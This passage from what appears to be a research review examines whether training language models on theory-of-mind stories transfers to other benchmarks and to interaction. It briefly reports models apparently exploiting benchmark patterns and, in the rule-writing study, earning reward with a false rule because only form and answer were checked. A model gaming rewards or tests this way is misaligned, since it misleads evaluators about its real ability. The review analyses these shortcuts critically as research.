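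They consider flagged collections acceptable for testing, and the model never saw ExploreToM's examples in training, so it can't have learned their quirks from them. But a higher ExploreToM score may not mean that the model reasons better about minds, because two simple rules answer 87% of the questions correctly. For instance, training on OpenToM's stories about moving objects may have made the model more likely to name the last container mentioned. The nine-point gain shows that something carried over from the training, but not what.

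The remaining gain, on ToMATO, is only 2.9 points. ToMATO is a collection of conversations between characters played by language models, and it passed the audit. The best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they did not count as a significant improvement. In their tests, asking the untrained model to reason first raised its OpenToM score by 3.9 points. The two studies' results therefore differ less on the size of transfer than their conclusions suggest.

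The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also has a weakness, because the fine-tuned model had learned to answer without reasoning and may have picked up habits that suited OpenToM's answer format. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on worked reasoning as well as answers. Zhong and colleagues left this out because good examples of reasoning are expensive to produce.

### A stronger case for transfer

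Wu and colleagues got larger gains. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 700 of their difficult questions, then tested it on six sets of questions from other sources. The average score rose from 61.4% to 73.6% when they rewarded mainly the answer, and to 75.6% when they also rewarded the quality and length of the reasoning.

With the simpler reward, almost half of the total gain came from SimpleToM, which has separate questions about what characters know, what they will do and whether their behaviour makes sense. The untrained model answered 94% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 57% of the questions about future behaviour, which rose to 86% after training. Training therefore narrowed the gap between knowing and doing on this written test.

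The score for judging behaviour rose even more, from 34% to 99%. A jump this large might mean the model had learned to apply knowledge it already had, or that these questions have a pattern of their own that it could exploit. Zhong and colleagues did not audit SimpleToM. On two of the other outside collections, about everyday social situations and white lies, scores rose by two points or less.

Roughly 30% of Wu and colleagues' questions are about intentions, more than for any other ability. On ToMBench, the fully trained model improved from 72% to 85% on intention questions, while its score on belief questions fell slightly. This fits the idea that intention questions are useful for training, but the researchers did not train a version without them for comparison.

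### Reasoning that matches the options

Written reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason at length with related models that answer more directly. On ToMATO, the reasoning models did slightly worse in every comparison. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5% without its reasoning mode and 64.8% with it. These models had learned to reason mainly about subjects such as mathematics and programming, while Zhong and colleagues trained theirs to reason about stories.

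Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models did much better on Hi-ToM without the answer options. When given the options, the models often looked for the most likely match instead of working out the answer. An agent in a game rarely gets a list of possible intentions, so a model that relies on one may do worse there.

On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. The researchers conclude that long reasoning can be harmful on complex questions. Their setup may exaggerate the effect for some models, because they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where that limit would cut off English text, so some may have been unfinished.

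### Connecting perception, belief and action

The October 2026 study of if–then rules, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tried to make the reasoning shorter and more useful. In one of its stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk while she is busy. A model can predict her next action from her belief, using the rule that if she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

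The researchers trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on four collections of stories and tested them on other questions from the same collections. These are the average scores:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, writing a rule first | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning freely | 67.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 66.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rules and answers | 61.4% |

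The 7.2-point advantage of writing rules came mostly from Hi-ToM and ToMi, which both failed Zhong and colleagues' audit. The advantage was 11 or 12 points on those two collections, but only about two points on OpenToM and four on BigToM, the one collection that includes questions about how beliefs lead to actions. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding compact rules for predictable stories. The study did not test transfer to a new collection.

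On average, supervised fine-tuning on the rules lowered accuracy by about five points compared with training on answers alone. But a small amount of it seems to have prepared models well for reinforcement learning. The rule-writing models were first fine-tuned on at most 100 examples from each collection, and without this step their advantage over free reasoning shrank to 0.84 points.

The reward depended on whether the rule had the right form and the answer was correct, not on whether the rule was true or the model had used it. After training, the smallest model correctly answered that Noah would look for his sweater in the bucket, even though its rule was that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket.

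### From stories to interaction

All these models were trained on finished stories, with questions that specified whose mind to consider. In a game of Diplomacy, the French player has to notice, without prompting, that England's plans for its fleet are worth considering.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* is the most direct test of whether training on stories helps in conversation. The researchers adapted the training methods from ExploreToM and from Lu and colleagues' study, partly by rewriting the stories in the first person. Neither method significantly improved the models' work with simulated users on problems such as mathematics, programming and editing. In emotional support, reinforcement learning slightly improved Llama-3.1-8B's listening but lowered its ethical conduct score by 0.35 to 0.40 points, from a starting score of just under 6.

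The researchers also asked 100 people to rank anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. The Llama version trained with reinforcement learning came first 11% of the time and the untrained version 19%, but the overall ranking differences were not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against theory-of-mind training in general, because both methods originally relied on collections that Zhong and colleagues later flagged. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a model trained on cleaner stories. The tests also measured how useful or supportive the replies were, not whether the model had understood what the user intended.

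The story results are more useful for designing intention supervision than as evidence that it will work. Intentions look like a promising training target because tracking objects is often not enough to infer them. But models can also find shortcuts to predicting intention labels, as when the Among Us crewmates simply voted for whoever spoke. Before training on recorded games, researchers could run an audit like Zhong and colleagues' to see how well the labels can be predicted by simple rules, such as assuming that a player will repeat their last move. They could then test the trained model against opponents for whom those rules fail.

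The poor transfer of supervised fine-tuning suggests that intention losses that use only a label might transfer poorly too, but this evidence is not decisive. Agents usually train on these losses alongside their main task, whereas the fine-tuned story models were trained only to answer questions. The listening loss in Among Us used only labels and still improved play.

Riemer and colleagues object that most theory-of-mind tests don't measure whether a model adapts to a new partner, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own evaluation. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on intention questions and another on the same number of belief questions, then having each play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers can read.
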